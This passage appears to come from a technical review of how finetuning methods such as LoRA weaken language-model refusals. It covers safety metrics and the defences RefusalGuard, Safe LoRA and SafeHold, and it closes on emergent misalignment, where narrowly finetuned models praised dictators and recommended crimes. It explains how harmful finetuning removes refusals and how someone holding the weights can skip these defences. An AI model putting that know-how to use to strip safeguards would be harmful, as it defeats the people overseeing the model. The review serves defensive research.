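where $n_{\text{answered}}$ counts every answer except "unknown", and $n_{\text{stereotyped}}$ counts those that fit the stereotype. For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply the result by one minus the accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 30 of the other 40. The formula gives 0.5, and multiplying by 0.4 gives a bias score of 0.2. A score of zero means that the answers lean neither way.

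Before finetuning, the models differed mainly on ambiguous questions. Qwen was correct on 95 per cent of them, Mistral on 66, Llama on 57 and Gemma on 28. On clear questions, all four scored between 80 and 90 per cent.

Finetuning reduced accuracy on both ambiguous and clear questions. On ambiguous ones, a quarter of the training configurations lost 13 percentage points or more. LoRA, prompt tuning and P-tuning significantly lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions, and the last two also lowered it on clear questions. IA3 caused no significant decline on either. The bias score for clear questions rose slightly overall, but no single method changed it significantly.

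A finetuned model can refuse about as often as before and still do worse on the bias test. Llama's safety score hardly changed, but its accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by at least 30 percentage points in a quarter of its configurations. Qwen's results on the bias test did not clearly decline. P-tuning with 50 or 100 vectors raised average safety but lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions by 24 and 22 points, respectively.

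A lower bias score isn't always an improvement either. Gemma's score on ambiguous questions fell significantly, but so did its accuracy. Its wrong answers had presumably become more evenly divided between the two people. A model that always picked between them at random would have a bias score near zero but would never give the correct answer, "unknown".

Accuracy fell for nearly all nine social categories in the test, with the largest drops for sexual orientation and nationality. On clear questions about disability and about race or ethnicity, accuracy fell and bias rose. DPO did less damage than supervised finetuning, as did the lower learning rate compared with the higher one. Some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with stereotypes, because the test requires the model to return only its chosen option, and finetuning on long conversations could make it worse at that.

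### Finetuning on code

To see whether conversational data were responsible, Taraghi and colleagues finetuned another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a collection of 20,000 programming exercises. They used the same four base models and four PEFT methods, but only supervised finetuning at the lower learning rate.

Finetuning on code significantly lowered safety, as well as accuracy on ambiguous questions, and it increased bias on clear questions. Prompt tuning and P-tuning again caused the largest losses. However, safety did not differ significantly between the coding runs and conversational runs with matching settings. The coding results include badly damaged models because the researchers had no suitable test of coding ability to identify them. Including these models may help explain why the average decline was significant for code but not for conversation.

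### Is LoRA safer than full finetuning?

The few direct comparisons of LoRA and full finetuning don't show that LoRA preserves refusals better, even though it often preserves more of a model's old abilities.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, studied LLaVA-v1.5, a model for images and text. Its developers had finetuned the chatbot Vicuna on images with questions and answers, together with ordinary text conversations. Versions trained with LoRA and with full finetuning already existed for two model sizes. The researchers checked the training data with Llama Guard, removed the 247 unsafe examples they found, and trained new versions on the remaining data.

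The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, on harmful text-only requests. The requests come from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful instructions, and from the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest.

| Model size and test | Vicuna | Full, original data | LoRA, original data | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
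| 7 billion, XSTest | 9.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 13 billion, AdvBench | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 13 billion, XSTest | 5.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

With the original data, LoRA was less safe in all four comparisons. With the cleaned data, LoRA was slightly safer in two and slightly less safe in one. In the fourth, its attack success rate was 4 points higher, or eight more answered requests out of 200. Zong and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally safe on clean data. They suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of harmful examples. This fits the results, but they didn't vary the number of harmful examples to test it.

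The attack success rates also depend on a crude measure. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases, even if the reply was useless. They also report only one figure for each condition, so it is unclear how much the rates would vary between training runs.

Removing harmful examples helped, but ordinary finetuning still weakened refusals, and both methods left the models less safe than Vicuna.

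More recent evidence is limited. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that LoRA weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1 8B more than full finetuning did, but its harmless-looking training data were designed to weaken refusals, so the result may not apply to ordinary use. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compare LoRA with full finetuning for teaching a model to refuse, but a method that does this well may not preserve refusals during other training.

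The learning rate can determine the result of a comparison between finetuning methods, as it did when Alderete and colleagues trained prompt classifiers. It could also affect any safety comparison that tries only one learning rate per method. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Zong and colleagues tuned both methods to reach the same performance on the intended task.

LoRA and full finetuning probably carry similar risks on clean data, though LoRA may be more sensitive to a few harmful examples. Even with LoRA alone, finetuning can make a model more or less safe. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), finetuning on benign data with LoRA raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82 to 95 per cent. The mathematics finetuning in *RefusalGuard* had the opposite effect. A developer can't predict which will happen from the finetuning method or from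 how harmless the data looks.

### What an average can hide

The average change in a model's safety is a poor guide to how safe it is after finetuning. Mistral began with a safety score of 55.2, so it could gain almost 45 points, while Llama could gain only 6. In the part of their data that Taraghi and colleagues examined in more detail, Mistral was still the least safe of the four models after finetuning. Gemma was still safer than Qwen, although Gemma had declined most on average and Qwen had the best average change.

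Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure safety together with performance on the intended task. They finetuned four models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. After finetuning on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's share of harmful replies fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes over the data and less common later, so the result also depends on when training stops.

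Finetuning changes safety more in some hazard categories than in others. In Taraghi and colleagues' conversational experiments, P-tuning reduced safety in all 11 categories and prompt tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each improved it in six. Across all methods, safety fell significantly for child abuse content, adult content, fraud and privacy violations, and rose significantly for malware.

Part of this pattern comes from the models' starting scores. They had averaged 98 per cent on child abuse content, which left almost no room for improvement, but only 68 per cent on malware, where Mistral had scored 13 per cent. The low starting scores could explain why malware scores improved in this study, although Qi and colleagues had found malware among the more vulnerable categories. Each category has only 30 requests, so a single changed reply moves one model's category score by 3.3 points.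 Even so, a small drop in the overall score should concern a developer if it comes mostly from requests for child abuse material.

The choice of judge can change the measured rate of unsafe replies as much as finetuning does. Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 19,800 replies that Llama Guard 2 had already judged. The judges agreed on 86 to 93 per cent of replies, depending on the finetuning method, and ranked the four methods in the same order. But GPT-4.1 rated 21.1 per cent of the replies from IA3 models unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 rated 17.8 per cent unsafe. The 3.3-point difference is more than three times IA3's average improvement in the same runs. Since GPT-4.1 didn't judge the original models, the check supports the ranking of the methods but can't confirm that IA3 made models safer.

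Simpler judges can miss harmful replies. Qi and colleagues describe a reply that gave instructions for attacking a website and then warned that such attacks were illegal and unethical. A keyword search counted these words as signs of a refusal, while GPT-4 gave the reply the highest harmfulness score. In their comparison of 400 replies, GPT-4 and human judges mostly agreed on whether a reply was harmful, but agreed less often on the exact score.

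Whether finetuning appears to make a model safer can depend on which requests are used to test it. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K made it safer than the original model on one collection of unsafe prompts, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Results also depended on whether replies were judged for harm or for compliance, because a model can comply with a dangerous request by giving safe general advice. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the share of harmful replies often fell during training while the share of compliant ones rose.

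Safety judges make a different kind of error on badly damaged models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B on ARC, a set of science questions answered with a single letter. The model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3 rated many of these replies unsafe, although they could not help anyone. The measured share of harmful replies rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent, mostly because of these mistakes.

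Removing damaged models avoids this error but can make a finetuning method look better than it is. Taraghi and colleagues trained 18 Llama models with prompt tuning and excluded at least 15 of them, 13 because they conversed very poorly and two because they failed to generate text. Llama's apparent stability under prompt tuning is therefore based on at most three models. A developer who tried the same combination would most likely have got a model too damaged to use.

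## Why finetuning weakens refusals and how to protect them

Even a low-rank update can disturb the refusal subspace, the few directions in the hidden representations that refusals seem to depend on. The defences RefusalGuard, Safe LoRA and SafeHold all reduced harmful compliance in their developers' tests, but their drawbacks are less clear. None of them works unless whoever controls the training applies it.

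### Refusal depends on a few directions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) argued that moving a model's hidden representations along a single direction changes whether the model refuses. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) reported a small experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code. Steering the model's representations away from refusal raised its compliance with 30 harmful requests from about 10 to 63 per cent.

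Later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that several directions can take part. *RefusalGuard* builds on this work and describes refusal as a cone. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the cone contains every combination of them with no negative weights:

$$C = \Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j u_j : a_j \ge 0\Big\}.$$

The refusal subspace also includes combinations with negative weights, so a movement can stay inside the subspace whether it goes towards refusal or away from it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports four coordinates, so the subspace has four dimensions out of 4,096.

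The refusal subspace is small enough for a low-rank update to disturb. Let $U$ be the matrix with columns $u_1, \dots, u_k$. If LoRA adds $\Delta W x$ to a representation, the change along the refusal directions is $U^{\top}\Delta W x$, which is only four numbers. A rank-8 update can vary its output in eight directions, twice as many as it needs to reach the whole subspace. A small rank therefore doesn't protect refusals by itself.

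A random update would mostly miss these directions, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about $\sqrt{4/4096}$, or 3 per cent, of its length in a given four-dimensional subspace. Training on harmful examples directly favours changing these directions, because refusing raises the loss. Benign examples may have a weaker effect of the same kind, since they all reward answering. According to earlier research that Tian and colleagues cite, even limited finetuning on harmful data can substantially weaken a model's safety, so deliberately removing refusals takes little training.

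A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden representations of three models before and after harmful finetuning. In the late layers, the probes ranked a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one over 97 per cent of the time, even in the finetuned models. In a separate test, those models complied with 97 to 98 per cent of harmful requests. This fits the routing account of Guo and colleagues, in which safety training connects existing knowledge of harm to a refusal. But Tian's team trained new probes for each model, so the result doesn't show that the original mechanism survived. The probes may also have relied on differences in topic or wording.

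### Measuring damage to the refusal subspace

*RefusalGuard* measures how far finetuning moves harmful prompts away from the original refusal subspace. For a prompt with hidden representation $h$, the coordinates in that subspace are $z = U^{\top}h$. The paper tracks the length of $z$ and the cosine similarity between $h$ and its projection onto the subspace. This cosine, which the paper calls alignment, simplifies to

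$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and one refusal direction $(1, 0)$, the coordinate is 3 and the alignment is 0.6. The paper calls a fall in either number directional drift.

The subspace itself can also rotate. To measure this, the researchers extract a new set of refusal directions $U_t$ from the finetuned model and compare it with the original set $U_0$:

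$$\text{cone drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_0^{\top}U_t \rVert_*.$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ stands for the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Cone drift is therefore one minus the average cosine. It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Distortion is a change in how evenly a representation spreads over the refusal directions. The paper turns the coordinates into shares and computes their entropy:

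$$p_j = \frac{|z_j|}{\sum_i |z_i|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j.$$

Four equal shares give the highest possible entropy, 1.386. The entropy falls if one direction dominates, which the paper describes as a more fragile state.

Interference measures how much of the training signal acts on the refusal subspace. If a training step would move the representation of a harmful prompt by $\Delta h$, then

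$$\text{interference} = \frac{\lVert U_0U_0^{\top}\Delta h \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}.$$

With refusal direction $(1, 0)$, movements of $(-3, 4)$ and $(3, 4)$ both have an interference of 0.6, although the second goes towards refusal. A high value therefore doesn't by itself mean that refusals are getting weaker.

Harmful finetuning with either LoRA or plain ReFT degraded the refusal subspace of Llama-3.1-8B. Alignment and coordinate length fell, while cone drift, interference and the attack success rate rose. The table gives the appendix's figures for layer 16, where plain ReFT did the most damage.

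| Measure | Before finetuning | Plain ReFT | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Length of $z$, relative to the original | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

A cone drift of 0.31 means an average cosine of 0.69, or a rotation of about 46 degrees if all four angles are equal. Using another method, Tian and colleagues found a comparable rotation: after harmful finetuning, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by an average of 54 degrees across five models. Their result makes it more believable that finetuning reorganizes this part of the representations, although the direction they measured isn't the same as a refusal direction.

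The alignment of 0.91 before finetuning is surprisingly high. Its square is 0.83, so four directions out of 4,096 would account for 83 per cent of the squared length of a harmful prompt's representation, which seems too much for refusal alone. The subspace probably also holds information that the model uses for other purposes, which would make it hard to protect without side effects. Tian and colleagues cite *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe and colleagues, 2026), which studies this kind of overlap.

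The evidence for distortion is weaker because the reported numbers conflict. Under plain ReFT, average entropy fell from 1.384 to 1.252, and the average share of the largest coordinate rose from 0.31 to 0.53. If the largest of four coordinates has a share of 0.53, entropy can be at most 1.21, which occurs when the other three are equal. Averaging over prompts can't raise that limit, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or follow a different definition.

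### Penalizing edits to the refusal subspace

RefusalGuard trains a LoReFT edit with an extra term in the loss. Before training, the developer extracts the refusal directions $U_\ell$ from the original model at each edited layer $\ell$ and keeps them fixed. If the edit changes $h$ to $\Phi_\ell(h)$, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|P_\ell|}\sum_{p \in P_\ell} \big\lVert U_\ell^{\top}\big(\Phi_\ell(h_{\ell,p}) - h_{\ell,p}\big) \big\rVert^2\right],$$

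where $P_\ell$ is the set of edited positions and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training examples. Suppose an edit changes $(2, 1, -1)$ to $(5, 1, -1)$. If the first coordinate is the refusal direction, the squared change is 9. If the second is, the change along it is zero and the edit incurs no penalty.

A LoReFT edit moves the representation within the subspace spanned by the rows of $R$. Training can avoid the penalty by making those rows perpendicular to the refusal directions. The edit then leaves the refusal coordinates at that layer unchanged for every prompt, including harmful prompts absent from the training data. Training could also find an edit that avoids the refusal directions only on the training prompts, in which case the refusal coordinates could still change on other prompts.

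The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives plain ReFT. Results for Llama-3.1-8B show what each increase costs:

| $\lambda$ | Attack success rate (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 78.1 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77.2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 76.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 74.9 |

A moderate penalty prevented most of the damage with little downside. This is the best evidence for the method because it compares the same kind of edit with and without the penalty. It also supports the causal account better than the drift measurements do. Many quantities change steadily during finetuning and would correlate with the attack success rate, but here the researchers restricted changes to the refusal subspace and compliance fell.

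The main results compare RefusalGuard with LoRA and two other defences after harmful finetuning. Circuit Breaker trains a model to divert the representations that lead to harmful output, and RepBend pushes the representations of safe and unsafe content apart. The table shows attack success rate on AdvBench and accuracy on GSM8K, both in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B, attack success | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K |
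|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0 | 73.0 | 26.0 | 67.5 |
| RepBend | 12.0 | 70.5 | 14.5 | 65.0 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85 | 67.0 | 1.25 | 60.4 |

On both models, the safer the method, the lower its score in mathematics. RefusalGuard's accuracy on Llama was 9 points below LoRA's. The training examples were harmful requests and answers, so GSM8K here measures how well the model kept an existing skill. *RefusalGuard* argues that the loss is too small to count as catastrophic forgetting, but it would still matter to anyone who needs the model to do mathematics. The comparison doesn't include plain ReFT, so the table can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of using ReFT instead of LoRA.

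The downside was smaller with benign training data, the more relevant case for most developers. The table shows accuracy on the task used to finetune the model. MedQA contains medical questions, and OpenOrca contains general instructions.

| Model and training data | LoRA, attack success | RefusalGuard, attack success | LoRA, accuracy | RefusalGuard, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 36.0 | 3.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
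| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 35.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca | 37.0 | 4.8 | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 42.0 | 5.0 | 78.0 | 74.3 |

These results need independent replication. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 6.9 per cent of unsafe prompts after LoRA finetuning on GSM8K, far below the 36 per cent here, though they used different prompts and a different judge. The paper's own figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. In the test of different penalties, the attack success rate never fell below 7 per cent, even before finetuning, yet in the main test it was 0.85 per cent after harmful finetuning. On GSM8K, the exact-match scores are higher than the accuracy scores, although the paper describes exact match as the stricter measure.

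Another limitation is that the penalty, by design, covers only the direct change at an edited layer, while later layers compute from the whole vector. An edit perpendicular to the refusal directions can therefore still change the refusal coordinates in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found that perpendicular directions need not be independent when a researcher intervenes on them.

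### Safe LoRA: correcting the adapter after training

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, leave LoRA training as it is and correct the adapter afterwards. They need no extra data, only the weights of the model before and after its safety training. For each adapted matrix they compute

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the unaligned weights can come from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which Meta also released. $V$ then contains everything Meta changed to turn one into the other, including the ability to follow instructions. Hsu and colleagues treat the directions in $V$ as a safety subspace and project the learned update onto it:

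$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \hat{C}\,\Delta W \;\text{ if }\; \cos(\Delta W,\, \hat{C}\Delta W) < \tau.$$

The cosine similarity treats each matrix as one long vector. If the projected update is similar to the original, Safe LoRA keeps the original, assuming it was already compatible with safety. With a higher threshold $\tau$, Safe LoRA projects more matrices.

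Computing the inverse is slow, so the researchers also use an approximation that takes 0.009 seconds instead of 2.2:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. It gave slightly better results than the exact formula, and the main results match those of the approximation.

The formulas don't fit the explanation well. The attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. If a square $V$ has an inverse, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. If $V$ has no inverse, neither does $V^{\top}V$, and the formula is undefined. The exact version of the projection still changed the results in their test, perhaps because of rounding errors.

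The approximation changes the update, but it isn't a projection, since doubling $V$ would double the result. Suppose $V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.3 and 0.1. Then $C$ is diagonal with entries of about 0.28 and 0.03, and it turns an update of $(1, 1)$ into $(0.28, 0.03)$. The update shrinks in both directions, but it shrinks most where safety training changed the weights least. The cosine similarity between the original and shrunken updates is 0.78, so Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.35 would leave the original unchanged.

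Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by undoing the finetuning. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task score for the harmful data and Alpaca is a chat-quality rating from 1 to 10. For the summarizing task, it is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries.

| Training data | Task score: original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Attack success (%): original | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
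|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 | 3.0 | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| Summaries with some harmful examples | 34 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
| Summaries only | 34 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Alpaca | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 |

When Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix after harmful finetuning, the model became almost indistinguishable from the original on both measures. That would happen if $C$ had shrunk the update to almost nothing.

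The summarizing results are stronger evidence, because the model kept its new skill while most of the unsafe behaviour disappeared. The researchers projected only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices in that experiment, so the other 57 probably held most of what the model had learned about summarizing. A useful control would be to delete the updates to the seven projected matrices altogether. If that worked equally well, the safety subspace would be unnecessary.

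The attack success rate in these tests counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase. This exaggerates the harm from finetuning on Alpaca, where the rate was 86.7 per cent but the average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5. Safe LoRA also helped less on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When that model was finetuned on summaries and some harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 20.6 to 10.3 per cent by projecting about 35 per cent of the matrices. Adding safety examples to the training data lowered it to 8.5 per cent. Adding them did little for Llama-2 on Alpaca, where they were a tiny share of a large dataset.

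### Why safety scores need accuracy scores beside them

A defence that prevents a model from learning anything would preserve its refusals perfectly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should first choose training settings to reach a target on the intended task, as a developer would, and only then compare safety. They tested Safe LoRA this way on four models and four tasks with checkable answers.

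For each model and task, they trained LoRA with four combinations of rank and adapted matrices and saved a version after each of five passes over the data. They kept the most accurate LoRA version. For Safe LoRA, they report both the most accurate version and the one with the fewest harmful replies. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the share of harmful replies, in per cent.

| Model and task | Before finetuning | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
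|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

Whether Safe LoRA looks successful can depend on which version is chosen. For Llama on GSM8K, the safest version was less than 4 points more accurate than the original model, so it had learned almost nothing. The most accurate version was a success, since it was nearly as accurate as LoRA and gave less than half as many harmful replies. On the science questions, however, the most accurate Safe LoRA versions of both 8-billion-parameter models were less accurate and less safe than LoRA.

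The most accurate Safe LoRA version gave fewer harmful replies than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and it was less accurate than LoRA in 11. Two of the safety gains are doubtful because they come from Qwen models finetuned on ARC, which gave single-letter replies that the safety judge could not score reliably.

The safest versions of Safe LoRA gave fewer harmful replies than LoRA in 15 of 16 cases, but the comparison favours Safe LoRA. The researchers chose these versions using the same harmfulness scores that they report, while they chose the LoRA version by accuracy. A LoRA version chosen by its harmfulness score would also look safer.

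Even this study doesn't compare the methods at exactly equal accuracy, since the best version of each can still differ by several points. A stricter test would stop LoRA as soon as it matched the defended model's accuracy, then measure refusals. In the benign GSM8K experiment with RefusalGuard, that would mean stopping LoRA at 79.3 per cent instead of 81.0. The gap in attack success is so large that it would probably remain, but this test would show how much of it comes from less training.

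### SafeHold: practising refusals during training

Tian and colleagues developed SafeHold for companies that offer finetuning as a service. It puts refusals into every training step, in response to a weakness in defences that protect only the start of a reply. After harmful finetuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was still likely to open with a refusal on many requests, but it often went on to comply. Of 32 harmful requests with an initial refusal probability above 0.9, 22 received replies that began as refusals and then became harmful.

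Before training, the company selects eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. It also records how the original model would begin its reply to each request. If $q_i$ is the original model's probability distribution over the first token and $p_i$ is the current model's, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\ln\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)} + \lambda_c\,L_{\text{refusal}}.$$

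$L_{\text{user}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The middle term sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and grows as the current model's first-token probabilities move away from the original model's. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, and the probability of a refusal's opening token fell from 0.9 in the original model to 0.1 in the current one, the inner sum would be 1.76. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the ordinary finetuning loss on the full text of the standard refusal, averaged over its tokens. At each step, the company computes all three terms and updates the LoRA adapter once, without needing to detect which customer examples are harmful.

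The researchers finetuned five models on harmful data and tested them with three collections of requests for malicious code. These are the average attack success rates:

| Condition | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0 |
| No defence | 95.1 |
| LiSA, the best earlier defence in the test | 47.4 |
| SafeHold, first-token term only | 71.9 |
| SafeHold, refusal term only | 43.3 |
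| SafeHold, both terms | 23.0 |

With both terms, the finetuned models complied with requests for malicious code less than half as often as the original models. SafeHold thus preserved existing safety and also taught the models to refuse requests they had previously answered.

SafeHold's lead depends heavily on the weight of the refusal term, $\lambda_c$. The 23.0 per cent is for $\lambda_c = 1$. The averages for the other weights are 48.5 per cent at $\lambda_c = 0.5$, slightly worse than LiSA, and 37.6 per cent at $\lambda_c = 2$. The researchers compared these weights on the same test questions used for the headline results, so $\lambda_c = 1$ may have come out best partly by chance. A company protecting a new model couldn't assume that the same weight would work as well.

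SafeHold also did well on harmless requests. Its models refused 2.7 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 4.3 per cent for the original models. On HumanEval, they solved 48.4 per cent of the programming problems, compared with 42.0 per cent for the original models and 38.2 per cent for the undefended models. However, the undefended models refused 59 per cent of the safe prompts, which is puzzling because they complied with 95 per cent of the requests for malicious code. Harmful finetuning should make both kinds of refusal rarer, so the training or the judging may have had a side effect that also distorts the comparison with SafeHold.

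These experiments used only harmful training data, and HumanEval tested abilities the models already had, so the results don't show how well a model can learn a customer's legitimate task while SafeHold is active. The comparison also leaves out Safe LoRA and RefusalGuard, so there is no direct evidence on which of the three works best.

### Who has to apply each defence

| Defence | When it acts | What it requires | Who has to apply it |
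|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalGuard | During ReFT training | The original model's refusal directions | Whoever trains the edit |
| Safe LoRA | After training, before use | The weights before and after safety training | Whoever deploys the finetuned model |
| SafeHold | During LoRA training | Eight harmful requests, a standard refusal and the original model | The company that runs the training |

A finetuning service can enforce any of these defences, because its customers supply the data but don't control the loss or receive the weights. That helps honest customers whose data weaken refusals by accident, and it makes deliberate misuse harder. A customer who knows the defence may still be able to design data that get around it, a risk Hsu and colleagues acknowledge for Safe LoRA.

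Someone who can download the model can avoid these defenses by setting the penalty in RefusalGuard to zero, skipping the projection in Safe LoRA or leaving out the extra terms in SafeHold. Ordinary training software omits all three by default. Protecting a finetuned model before releasing it doesn't solve the problem either, because the recipient can detach an unmerged adapter or finetune the model again.

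To limit what such a person can do, a developer would have to make the released weights resistant to later finetuning. Vaccine, an earlier method, is meant to do this by strengthening the model before anyone else adapts it. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the average attack success rate after harmful finetuning was 93.9 per cent with Vaccine and 95.1 per cent without any defence. They ran Vaccine themselves as a competitor to their own method, so better settings might have lowered its rate, but the rate would have to fall much further for Vaccine to offer real protection.

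## Broad misbehaviour learned through a small adapter

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after finetuning on examples that are flawed in one narrow way. The model gives harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to its training data. This differs from a loss of refusals, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. A rank-1 LoRA can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. The effect is much weaker in some models than in others, and researchers dispute how robust it is.

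### The first demonstration

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the finetuned models praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

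A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled text doesn't count.

By this measure, about 20 per cent of the finetuned GPT-4o's replies to eight test questions were misaligned. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how common the misbehaviour was.

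Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. But this difference doesn't appear in every model. When Nadaf finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both datasets, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of replies were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version.

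### Why researchers use a rank-1 adapter

Full finetuning changes billions of weights, so it is hard to find the change that causes the misbehaviour. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for simpler cases. They trained models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and reproduced the misbehaviour with a single rank-1 LoRA. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later reused this setup in *An Emergent Mirage*.

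At rank 1, the LoRA matrix $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^{\top}$, so

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(a^{\top}x)\,b.$$

The vector that a rank-1 LoRA adds always lies along $b$, and $a^{\top}x$ sets its strength and sign. A steering vector also adds a vector along one direction, but with the same strength at every token. With $\alpha = 1$ and $a = (1, -1)$, the input $(3, 1)$ gives a strength of 2, $(1, 3)$ gives −2 and $(2, 2)$ gives 0. A rank-1 LoRA can therefore push strongly in one direction at one token, push in the opposite direction at the next and have no effect at a third.

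A researcher can record this one number at each token to see when the adapter acts. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) did this for an adapter that improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. That adapter had a rank-1 pair on every weight matrix, 448 in all, so it wrote along many directions, whereas isolating one direction requires an adapter on a single matrix.

A rank-1 change isn't necessarily weak, either. Rao and colleagues followed earlier work in setting $\alpha$ to 256 for their rank-1 adapter, so the model multiplied the learned product by 256, compared with 2 for their rank-32 adapter.

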